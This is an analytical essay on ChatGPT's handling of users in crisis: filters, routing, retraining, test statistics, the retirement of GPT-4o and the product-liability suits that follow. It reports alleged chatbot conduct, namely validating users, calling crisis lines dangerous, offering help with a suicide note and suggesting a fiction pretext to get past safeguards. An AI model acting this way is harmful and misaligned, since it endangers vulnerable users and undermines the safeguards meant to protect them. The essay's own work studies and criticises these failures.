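The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. If this is right, the filter detected at least some of the danger, but the company had no adequate response to it.

Responding to every flag, for example by calling a parent, would be difficult because suicidal messages are so rare that most flags could be false alarms. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in every 10,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A hypothetical filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 1% of all other messages would flag four or five suicidal messages and about 100 harmless ones in every 10,000. About 96% of its alarms would be false.

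Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence than one flag, though, and a company can set a higher bar for contacting a person than for changing what the chatbot does. By September 2026 OpenAI was testing a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results with this safeguard on conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests.)

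The easiest response to a flag is to show a crisis line number. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that users can easily ignore such messages. The number is also unlikely to help much if a chatbot the user already trusts argues against calling it. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on 2 July 2025 after months of confiding in GPT-4o. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, her mother alleges that when Alice said she did not want to call a crisis line, GPT-4o agreed and told her that such lines could "feel downright dangerous".

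In September 2025, OpenAI also began passing some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said this model applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). This is a change to the product, but it relies on a difference in how the models were trained. It can fail if the detector misses the distress or if the second model is no better than the first.

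A reasoning model can score lower on safety tests than a faster model. In the December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 68% on a test of conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The faster GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88%. On emotional reliance, the scores were 79% and 95%. The next reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 92% and 96% on the two tests. OpenAI can choose which model handles a conversation, so these scores don't show that users in crisis got the weaker one. But it has to check again which model is safer whenever it replaces either of them.

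### Retraining for distress

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. It had written detailed guides to good and bad replies and asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies. More than 170 clinicians helped with the research, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating different models' replies. OpenAI then used this work in post-training. The new rules required the model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be related to distress, and to pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

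OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall on hard cases, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
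| Acceptable replies in automated tests, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The automated tests and the estimates from real use compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The first two rows cover everyone with possible signs, including those ChatGPT answered well. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs.

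With 700 million weekly users, about 490,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Just over a million would show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about as many would show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Because these groups are such small shares of users, even a low error rate could distort the estimates. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce the whole psychosis figure, unless OpenAI corrected for those errors. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly.

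The improvement looks largest in the automated tests, which may be partly because OpenAI built them around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. If two models each failed on 10% of prompts, but never on the same ones, a test made up only of the first model's failures would give the first model 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good overall. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, but some of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from this effect. The estimates from real use do not have this problem, but they rely on OpenAI's own detection of rare conversations and its own definition of a bad reply.

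The clinicians' ratings are the best evidence in the table that the retraining helped, because they did not depend on an automated grader. They are also the results least favorable to OpenAI. Undesired replies to these hard conversations fell by 39% to 52%, so the retrained model still gave 48% to 61% as many as GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Two raters approving replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of them, and 68% of the time if each approved 80%. So the clinicians' agreement could be moderately good or barely better than chance, depending on how many replies they approved. A score of 92% on the automated test therefore means the model usually followed OpenAI's guide, but some competent clinicians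 would dispute what the guide asks for.

Retraining changed behaviour that product fixes had not. By OpenAI's measures, the new model was much less likely to go along with a delusion or to encourage a user to depend on it, whatever the user's age. It may also have become slightly less accurate. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated model answered 44% of questions correctly on a factual test, down from 46%. That difference is too small to show a general trade-off between safety and accuracy.

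Some of the gains did not fully carry over to the next model. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) showed that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August one. A month later, GPT-5.2 Instant scored above 99% on mental health. Each new model goes through its own training, so a developer has to check each one for these behaviours.

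### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in most of the early lawsuits, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It then restored the model for paying customers, some of whom said they preferred its warmth and conversational style. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again. OpenAI (2026) had justified the removal two weeks earlier by saying that newer models included what people liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The announcement did not mention the deaths or the lawsuits.

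Retiring a model from an app stops its behaviour there more reliably than a filter does, because users can no longer reach the model. However, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Another company could therefore still offer a companion chatbot running on GPT-4o, without ChatGPT's parental controls or routing.

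The episode also shows that safety and popularity can conflict. The customers who asked for GPT-4o back valued some of the qualities that the plaintiffs say made it dangerous. OpenAI said their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. A model can be warm and still disagree with the user, so these changes need not bring back sycophancy. But a developer that makes them needs a test that measures warmth and sycophancy separately.

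### What a test before release can detect

The simplest safety test gives the model one message and grades the reply. It costs little to run and is easy to repeat. It is good at finding blatant failures, such as giving instructions for self-harm to anyone who asks, but it cannot detect a problem that develops over a conversation.

In a fixed multi-turn test, the developer supplies a long conversation and the model writes the next reply. By November 2025, OpenAI's hardest tests typically used very long conversations in which an older model had already behaved badly. They check whether the new model can recover, which matters because a model is more likely to endorse a delusion if earlier replies in the conversation did. But the test ends after that one reply, so it doesn't show how the conversation would have continued.

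In a dynamic test, a second language model plays a person in distress and reacts to whatever the chatbot writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, describes a test of this kind that grades every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI designed the simulated users to draw out bad replies. They can lead the chatbot into many more situations than a fixed script can, but they may not behave like a real person who has slept badly for a week and has come to trust the chatbot.

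Developers can also measure a new model in real use by giving it to a small share of users and comparing its replies with the old model's. Few of these users will be in crisis, so the results are imprecise. OpenAI reported wide margins of error for its live results on GPT-5.1. A live trial also exposes users to any faults in the new model.

The length of a conversation matters because a small risk accumulates. If the chance of a harmful reply is p on every turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n turns is:

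P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 18% over 20 turns and 87% over 200. A total of 200 turns is not an extreme number for someone who used ChatGPT as heavily as Adam Raine's parents describe.

The assumption that failures are independent probably doesn't hold in real conversations. Failures may cluster among certain users. If a model fails on every turn with 1% of users and never with the rest, the average rate is still 1% per turn, but only 1% of long conversations contain a failure. The risk may also grow as the conversation gets longer. If it rises steadily from 0.01% on the first turn to 2% on the 200th, the chance of at least one failure is again about 87%, but a test of first replies would measure a failure rate of only 0.01%.

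OpenAI's dynamic tests report the share of replies that comply with its policies, which does not show whether failures are spread across many conversations or concentrated in a few. A score of 90% could mean that every conversation contained a few bad replies, or that one conversation in ten went wrong from beginning to end. It would be more informative to report the share of conversations without any serious failure, and how soon the model recovered after a serious failure.

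The number of test conversations limits what a good result can prove. If a model gets through 1,000 representative conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million people with suicidal thoughts would encounter 3,000 failures a week, even if each had only one conversation that week. Difficult cases help developers find faults, but OpenAI says that failure rates on them do not represent ordinary use. Developers also need very large samples to estimate how common the faults are.

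### The allegation about GPT-4o's testing

Alice Carrier's mother repeats the November plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI compressed months of GPT-4o's safety testing into one week. She also alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team to shorten the testing, and cites an employee's later admission that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The Raines also complain that OpenAI tested GPT-4o on single prompts.

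When the compressed schedule first became public in July 2024, OpenAI said it had not cut corners on safety. In response to a wrongful-death suit over a teenager, it denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged him to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that when the states sued in October 2026, OpenAI pointed to its current protections for minors and said "no system can be perfect". Those protections are relevant to what a court should order now, but they do not establish whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately in 2024.

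The complaint about method may matter more than the one about time. Several more months of testing with single prompts would probably have found few of the failures that the families describe, because those mostly appeared after weeks of conversation. OpenAI's own documents partly support this argument. The company says it had long tested for suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only in October 2025. On the new tests, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 51% for emotional reliance and 27% for mental health. OpenAI had therefore given hundreds of millions of users a model with faults that its standard tests did not measure. It probably had no equivalent tests for GPT-4o 15 months earlier.

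Alice Carrier's conversations also show why the timing of a test matters. Her mother accepts that ChatGPT replied appropriately in March 2024, when Alice asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and again in January 2025, when she wrote about hurting herself. ChatGPT would have passed a test based on either exchange. The complaint blames OpenAI's later updates for the change in its replies, but the length of time Alice had been using ChatGPT or its memory of earlier conversations could also explain it.

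A week was too short to observe people's attachment over months, but a developer can run thousands of simulated 200-turn conversations in a few days if it has already written the simulation and decided what counts as a failure. The families' case would therefore be stronger if they could show that OpenAI knew about such tests and chose not to run them, and weaker if nobody in the industry was yet testing for emotional reliance in this way.

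### How recent models score

The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 contains OpenAI's first tests specifically for users under 18. They came almost two years after Garcia sued Character.AI and a year after the Raines sued OpenAI. On hard cases involving eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, complied with the rules for teenagers 81% of the time, up from 64% for its predecessor. It scored 87% on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges and 99% on self-harm. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 94% to 92%. OpenAI describes some of these changes as gains but also says that none of the differences were statistically significant.

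The same card shows a clearer decline on the dynamic self-harm test, which is not specific to teenagers. The share of replies that violated OpenAI's policies tripled, from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model anyway because undesirable replies had not increased in live trials, and it said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

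OpenAI had better evidence for this decision than for releasing the sycophantic update in April 2025, because the live trial measured bad replies as well as whether users liked the model. But a live trial includes few people in crisis and could easily miss a modest increase in harm. The simulated conversations were harder than normal ones, but vulnerable users have hard conversations too. OpenAI did publish the result, which let outsiders see that a safety score had fallen before the release.

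OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its next large model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three dynamic tests and all six categories for under-18s. The company had built the new teenage safety training into post-training, which it says made the protections more consistent. It tested the under-18 behaviour with protections for minors in place, but ran its general tests of harmful requests on the model without outside safeguards. Testing with the protections in place is closer to what a teenager encounters, while testing the model alone shows what happens if the age estimate or another safeguard fails.

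The smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, showed no statistically significant improvement over their GPT-5.6 counterparts in the dynamic tests. This matters because smaller, cheaper models often serve more people. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a test called MentalHealthBench to the dynamic tests and those for under-18s. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes MentalHealthBench. OpenAI now tests for most of the problems in the early lawsuits and publishes the results alongside those for dangerous capabilities such as hacking.

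Common Sense Media, an outside child-safety organisation, reached a much worse verdict on ChatGPT for Teens. After extensive testing, it called the chatbot an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas. Bonifacic (2026) reported the findings in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* on 8 October, less than two months after the product's launch and five weeks after OpenAI reported better under-18 scores for GPT-6 Astra.

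Both results can be right. OpenAI measured the share of replies that met its own rules, but an outside group can reject those rules or decide that even a few failures are too many for a child. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, and its verdict is not an estimate of how often teenagers receive harmful replies. But it tested the product that OpenAI presents as its solution for minors, and it had no stake in OpenAI's definition of success. More independent testing would help, especially if testers could turn off the product's safeguards and examine the underlying model.

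### What each layer can contain

A product fix works best when the danger lies in a feature or in who can use it. Character.AI could stop romantic conversations with 14-year-olds by closing open-ended chat to minors, if it knew their ages. A parent can stop a teenager from talking to ChatGPT at three in the morning. Human reviewers can respond to an account with hundreds of explicit messages about suicide, which would also help adults if the company had someone to contact. None of these steps requires a better model, and companies could have taken most of them before the first lawsuit.

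Product fixes help less when the chatbot's replies are the danger, as in the conversations about Stoicism that Mathias Habib's family describes, or when a chatbot talks someone out of calling a crisis line. Routing can contain some of these failures, but only by passing the conversation to a better-trained model. Adults depend on the model's training even more than minors do, because age checks and parental controls do not cover them.

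Retraining is not enough by itself either. In OpenAI's hardest tests, its models still gave replies that broke its policies, and GPT-5.6 did worse on self-harm than the model it replaced. A developer can keep the same crisis filter and human reviewers when it changes models, so those safeguards can catch some of the harm if the new model is worse.

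## How a liability suit reaches training decisions

The families have to prove the elements of a legal claim, and showing that OpenAI trained or tested its models badly in general is not enough. Some elements need no evidence about training. For example, a plaintiff can use the chat log to prove that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note. But to prove that OpenAI could have built a safer model, the plaintiff will probably have to find out what OpenAI rewarded in post-training and which other versions it tried.

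### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict product liability, a company is responsible when a defect in its product injures someone, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. The plaintiff has to show that the company supplied the product, that it was defective when it reached the user, and that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so the plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and caused the harm as a result. Lawyers usually plead both, as Edelson PC did in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

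The allegation that OpenAI squeezed months of GPT-4o's testing into a week adds little to a strict-liability claim, which depends on whether the model was defective, however thoroughly it was tested. The allegation is central to a negligence claim, but the families would also have to show that better testing would have found the fault and that OpenAI would then have fixed the model or held it back.

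Legal duty depends more on the app than on how the model was trained. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman at Florida State University was planning. What OpenAI could have noticed depends on accounts, saved conversations and filters, and has little to do with the reward signals used in training.

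Some plaintiffs use criminal laws to argue negligence. Under a doctrine called negligence *per se*, a court can presume negligence if a defendant breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts four such claims among the first eight coordinated cases. The lawyers' petition to the Superior Court of California cites the state's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging suicide. A jury could compare ChatGPT's messages with the wording of the suicide law without learning how OpenAI trained the model. But that law punishes people who act deliberately, and no employee wrote the messages. The plaintiffs may therefore have to identify a decision about the model, such as the choice of its written rules, as the deliberate act.

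### California's two tests for a defective design

In California a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways. The state's supreme court set them out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a construction loader.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate uses this language in its federal suit, arguing that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and put family members at risk (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

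Jurors can apply this test by reading the conversations. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited it to cases in which users' everyday experience of a product supports a conclusion about how safe it should be. OpenAI can argue that people have no settled expectations about how a language model should respond two hundred turns into a conversation. That argument seems weak when a chatbot offers a teenager help with a suicide note, but it is stronger for Mathias Habib's conversations about Stoicism, where jurors may disagree about what a safe reply would have been.

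Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh how serious and how likely the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The *Barker* court also adopted an unusual rule that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a bereaved family showed causation, OpenAI would have to justify the way it trained GPT-4o.

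This may not apply to every family in the coordinated cases. Texas, where Zane Shamblin lived, requires the plaintiff to prove that a safer alternative design existed. The judge may have to decide which state's law governs the claims of users who lived outside California.

The consumer expectations test is easier for the families, but it reveals less about training. If jurors decide from the chat logs that ChatGPT was less safe than people expect, they can hold OpenAI liable without learning why the model wrote what it did. OpenAI could respond with any measure that prevents such replies, including a filter. The risk-benefit test makes training relevant because jurors have to compare the model with an alternative OpenAI could have released.

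### The same model without the approval signal

A plaintiff could propose, as the safer alternative, the same model trained without the reward that OpenAI added in April 2025, which was based on thumbs-up ratings. The change is narrow, and a jury could understand it.

The plaintiff would first have to show that OpenAI had trained the version they used on that signal. The Raines could not, because Adam died before the update. The example best fits someone harmed during the few days the update was live, or someone who used a later model with a similar signal. Other families would need a different alternative. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) notes that Zane Shamblin's parents blame ChatGPT as it was after its upgrade to GPT-4o, so the model before the upgrade is an obvious comparison.

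The two sides would then have to argue about five things:

- **Feasibility:** whether OpenAI could have trained the model without the signal at the time. This should be easy to show, because OpenAI still had the previous version and soon went back to it.
- **Cost:** what another training run, another round of tests and a later release would have cost. Keeping the old version a little longer would have cost much less than building a new one.
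- **Lost benefits:** whether the alternative would have been worse at other tasks. OpenAI could argue that users' ratings also identify confusing and unhelpful answers, and that the people who tried the update seemed to like it.
- **Effect on replies:** whether the alternative would have given fewer dangerous replies in conversations like the plaintiff's. The update included other changes, so a comparison of the two released versions would not isolate the signal.
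- **Effect on the outcome:** whether better replies would probably have prevented the injury.

Under California's rule, the plaintiff would have to prove most of the points about the last two, and OpenAI would have to defend itself on the first three. In Texas, the plaintiff would have to prove nearly everything.

Even a real improvement in training may not be enough for an individual plaintiff. Say that the released model gives a seriously harmful reply in 6% of simulated crisis conversations, and the alternative does so in 2%. (These figures are invented.) If the alternative never fails where the released model would have done well, the share of failures it prevents is:

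(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (6 − 2) / 6 ≈ 67%

Here p₁ is the failure rate of the released model and p₀ is that of the alternative. A plaintiff who received a harmful reply could say that the alternative would probably have spared them. If the alternative failed in 4% of conversations, the share of failures it would prevent would drop to 33%. That could still be a great many failures among millions of users, but any one plaintiff would probably have received a harmful reply anyway. Based on averages alone, the plaintiff needs an alternative that fails less than half as often as the released model.

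A plaintiff might therefore get better evidence from their own chat log. An expert could give the released model and the alternative model the conversation up to the dangerous reply, generate a thousand replies from each and count the harmful ones. But the released model's earlier replies would influence both models, so the test could understate the benefit of the alternative, which might never have led the conversation to that point. Restarting the conversation with a simulated user avoids this problem, but OpenAI could object that the simulated user is not the plaintiff.

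Some lawyers doubt that this analysis suits language models. As the National Law Review points out, developers cannot trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming, which makes it hard to say what they should have designed differently. This objection is weaker when the proposed alternative is a different way of training the model. An expert could compare two models without explaining which of their billions of numbers produced a sentence, just as medical researchers can show that a drug works before they understand how. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, developers also cannot defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

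OpenAI's later improvements may help the plaintiffs too, depending on the claim and the court. California courts normally exclude evidence of safety measures taken after an accident if the plaintiff offers it to prove negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this exclusion does not cover strict liability. The families in San Francisco could try to use the October 2025 retraining as evidence that the earlier design was defective, if the judge treats ChatGPT as a product. Federal courts exclude such evidence for both kinds of claim, but they can admit it if the defendant disputes that the improvement was feasible.

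### Warnings

A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that ordinary users would not recognise. In California, strict liability for failing to warn requires that the company knew of the danger or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge available at the time. Adding a warning would have been a change to the product, but plaintiffs need OpenAI's test results and internal discussions to prove what it knew. A company that never tested for emotional dependence may truthfully say it did not know about the problem, but the plaintiffs would answer that it could have known.

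In the Soelberg estate's case, Judge Richard Seeborg observed that what a company knew about the risk of self-harm may differ from what it knew about the risk of harm to others, according to the Daily Journal. Evidence that GPT-4o sometimes handled suicidal users badly would not establish that OpenAI knew the model could feed a man's suspicions about his mother.

The plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have changed what someone did. The San Francisco Focal reported that Mathias Habib's father said his son would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. A jury may well believe him, but many teenagers ignore warnings, and a family reading a notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes would not have learned that it might discuss suicide with their son.

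### Causation when the user chose suicide

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. A California appeals court refined the rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. A defendant who intentionally caused serious distress could be liable as long as the conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide.

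Under this rule, a family's case is harder to make if the chat log shows a teenager calmly planning his death over several weeks. OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court declined to hold non-therapist church counsellors liable for failing to prevent a young man's suicide. The families can reply that their complaint goes beyond a failure to prevent suicide, since they say ChatGPT took part by giving information about methods and discouraging the user from seeking help. OpenAI will also find it hard to argue that suicide was unforeseeable, because it has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

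Even if the company could foresee the death, the plaintiff must also show that its conduct caused it. Under California's usual jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor in causing harm if the same harm would have occurred without it. On this question, medical records, messages to friends and the chat log will probably matter more than evidence about post-training. Training becomes relevant again when the jury considers what a better reply would have been and whether OpenAI could have produced a model that gave it.

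### Design choices in *Raine* and OpenAI's answer

In their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, the Raines describe a chatbot that was "overwhelmingly friendly, always helpful and available". They blame specific decisions by OpenAI for the way it treated their son. They object to the changes to the rules on suicide and to an instruction to assume that users have good intentions. They also point out that OpenAI instructed the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text outright, but only to take care in conversations about suicide.

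The comparison with copyright helps the Raines because it suggests that firm refusals were feasible, but it does not prove that refusing would have been safer. Declining to reproduce a song harms nobody, while a chatbot that ends every conversation mentioning suicide may leave a person alone at a bad moment. A jury weighing risks and benefits would need evidence about replies between answering fully and ending the conversation, such as refusing to give information about methods while continuing to urge the person to contact someone.

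Written rules make good evidence because they have dates and jurors can read them. They also bear more directly on training than a complaint about parental controls does. But the Raines still have to show that the rules influenced the chatbot's replies. OpenAI replaced its refusal rule just before it launched GPT-4o, when most of the model's training was probably finished. If so, the new rule may have had little effect on the launch version and more on later updates. However, staff could have followed the new rule before OpenAI published it. Training records from the months before and after May 2024 would help show when the rule began to affect training.

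OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also attributed the harm to misuse. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

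Adam's history matters to causation, but it does not defeat the claim by itself. A defendant is generally responsible for making an existing condition worse, and a jury can divide responsibility among several causes. The repeated referrals could equally show that the safeguards often worked or that the model repeatedly detected the danger and still gave harmful replies between referrals, so jurors would need the whole log to judge.

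The defence based on the terms of use is probably the weakest. In California a manufacturer cannot use a standard contract to escape strict liability for a consumer's injuries, and minors can usually disown their contracts. Misuse is a stronger defence if OpenAI could not have foreseen it, but teenagers commonly use apps without permission, and developers have long known that people disguise forbidden requests as fiction. The Raines say that ChatGPT itself suggested this pretext to Adam.

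### Product or service

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service". Strict liability applies to products, so if Judge Schulman accepts that description, the families lose their strict-liability claims, which are their strongest. OpenAI has reasonable arguments for calling ChatGPT a service. Users receive no physical object, the company keeps changing the model after they sign up, and each conversation is different. Courts have also refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product-liability claims by readers who became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms.

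The families respond that OpenAI designs one model, distributes it to hundreds of millions of people and controls its safety in ways that no customer can. Courts created strict liability for manufacturers partly for these reasons. A therapist provides a service by exercising judgement with each patient, whereas every user of a given version of GPT-4o received the same trained model.

California courts reached mixed results in a similar dispute over social media in 2023. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms*, a state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product and dismissed a negligent-design claim, as the National Law Review notes. Later that year Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversaw the state's coordinated social-media cases, dismissed the product-liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. The federal judge in charge of the parallel national litigation asked whether each challenged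 function resembled a product, and refused to classify whole platforms. She allowed claims over features such as parental controls to proceed.

In *Garcia*, the first major ruling about a chatbot, Judge Anne Conway also looked at particular features. Character.AI had argued that software could not be a product because it was not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check and the lack of a way to report harmful Characters. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the decision as part of a broader move towards judging software by the function a plaintiff challenges.

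This approach suits claims about the app better than claims about training. An age check is clearly a feature. Sycophancy comes from training, but users see it only in the model's replies, so OpenAI can call a claim about sycophancy a complaint about expression. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge that the design feature is the reward signal, or the decision to train on it, and that the replies are evidence of its effects. The distinction seems sound to me in principle, because OpenAI chose the signal before any conversation began, but a court could find it artificial.

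Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Garcia had alleged that Character.AI was built on Google's architecture and that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. If other courts agree, a developer that supplies a model for another company's companion chatbot could face a product-liability claim over the model itself.

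The families could still pursue a negligence claim if a court accepted OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service, because negligence does not require a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) therefore overstates the description's importance when it predicts that acceptance would be "dispositive." Negligence was the claim that survived Judge Kuhl's ruling, and in March 2026 plaintiffs won verdicts against social-media companies in California and New Mexico over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). The families' case would be harder, though, because they would have to prove carelessness and could no longer make OpenAI justify its design under *Barker* or use the later retraining to prove a defect.

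### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. Social-media companies have often used it to defeat suits over users' posts. An AI company could argue that its model draws on text other people wrote and responds to users' prompts.

The immunity does not cover content that a company helped to create or develop. ChatGPT composes new sentences using a model that OpenAI trained, so no third party wrote the reply. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* describes the defence as highly unlikely to succeed. It might work better if a chatbot repeated a web page word for word, or if another user wrote the harmful description of a Character.AI persona.

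Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a company's own design decisions. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. A claim about a reward signal fits this pattern well, because OpenAI, rather than a user or outside author, chose what to reward.

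### Whether the output is protected speech

The First Amendment limits damages awards as well as statutes, and it protects people's right to receive speech. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character.AI comparing Garcia's suit with failed cases over music, films, television and video games. The company argued that if a song about suicide is protected, a court should not punish a chatbot's words either.

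Conway held that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. The company could have raised the defence again with more evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the ruling a "punt". That description is more accurate than the reading by Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, that the ruling found the output unprotected.

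Evidence about training could help either side. OpenAI might point to its written rules and post-training as editorial choices by people, to show that ChatGPT's replies express something. But the more control it claims over the replies, the harder it becomes to present a harmful one as an accident. The families also face a risk, because describing how deliberately OpenAI shaped the chatbot's manner could support the company's claim to be a speaker.

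Even if a chatbot's output is speech, some of it may be unprotected. In a 2014 case about a man who urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's supreme court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. On that reasoning, a claim that ChatGPT helped someone carry out a plan would be more likely to survive a free-speech defense than a claim that it made death sound peaceful. Claims about sycophancy would be among the more vulnerable to that defense, because they mostly concern validation and encouragement.

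### The position in December 2026

No appeals court has reviewed the *Garcia* order. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, and the settlement ended the case before trial. Her reasoning may persuade other judges, but it does not bind courts in California.

The coordinated ChatGPT cases have moved slowly. The February 2026 order paused them until a trial judge took over, and stopped further proceedings on whether the complaints were legally sufficient. Plaintiffs' lawyers said at a July hearing to expect 50 or more suits, in litigation that could last years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant. In August, Judge Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves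 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

The number of suits has grown much faster than the law that applies to them. On 1 December, The San Francisco Focal still described whether a chatbot is a product or a service as a central legal question. There were no reports of a trial date or of a ruling on a demurrer, the Californian motion in which a defendant argues that a complaint fails even if its facts are true.

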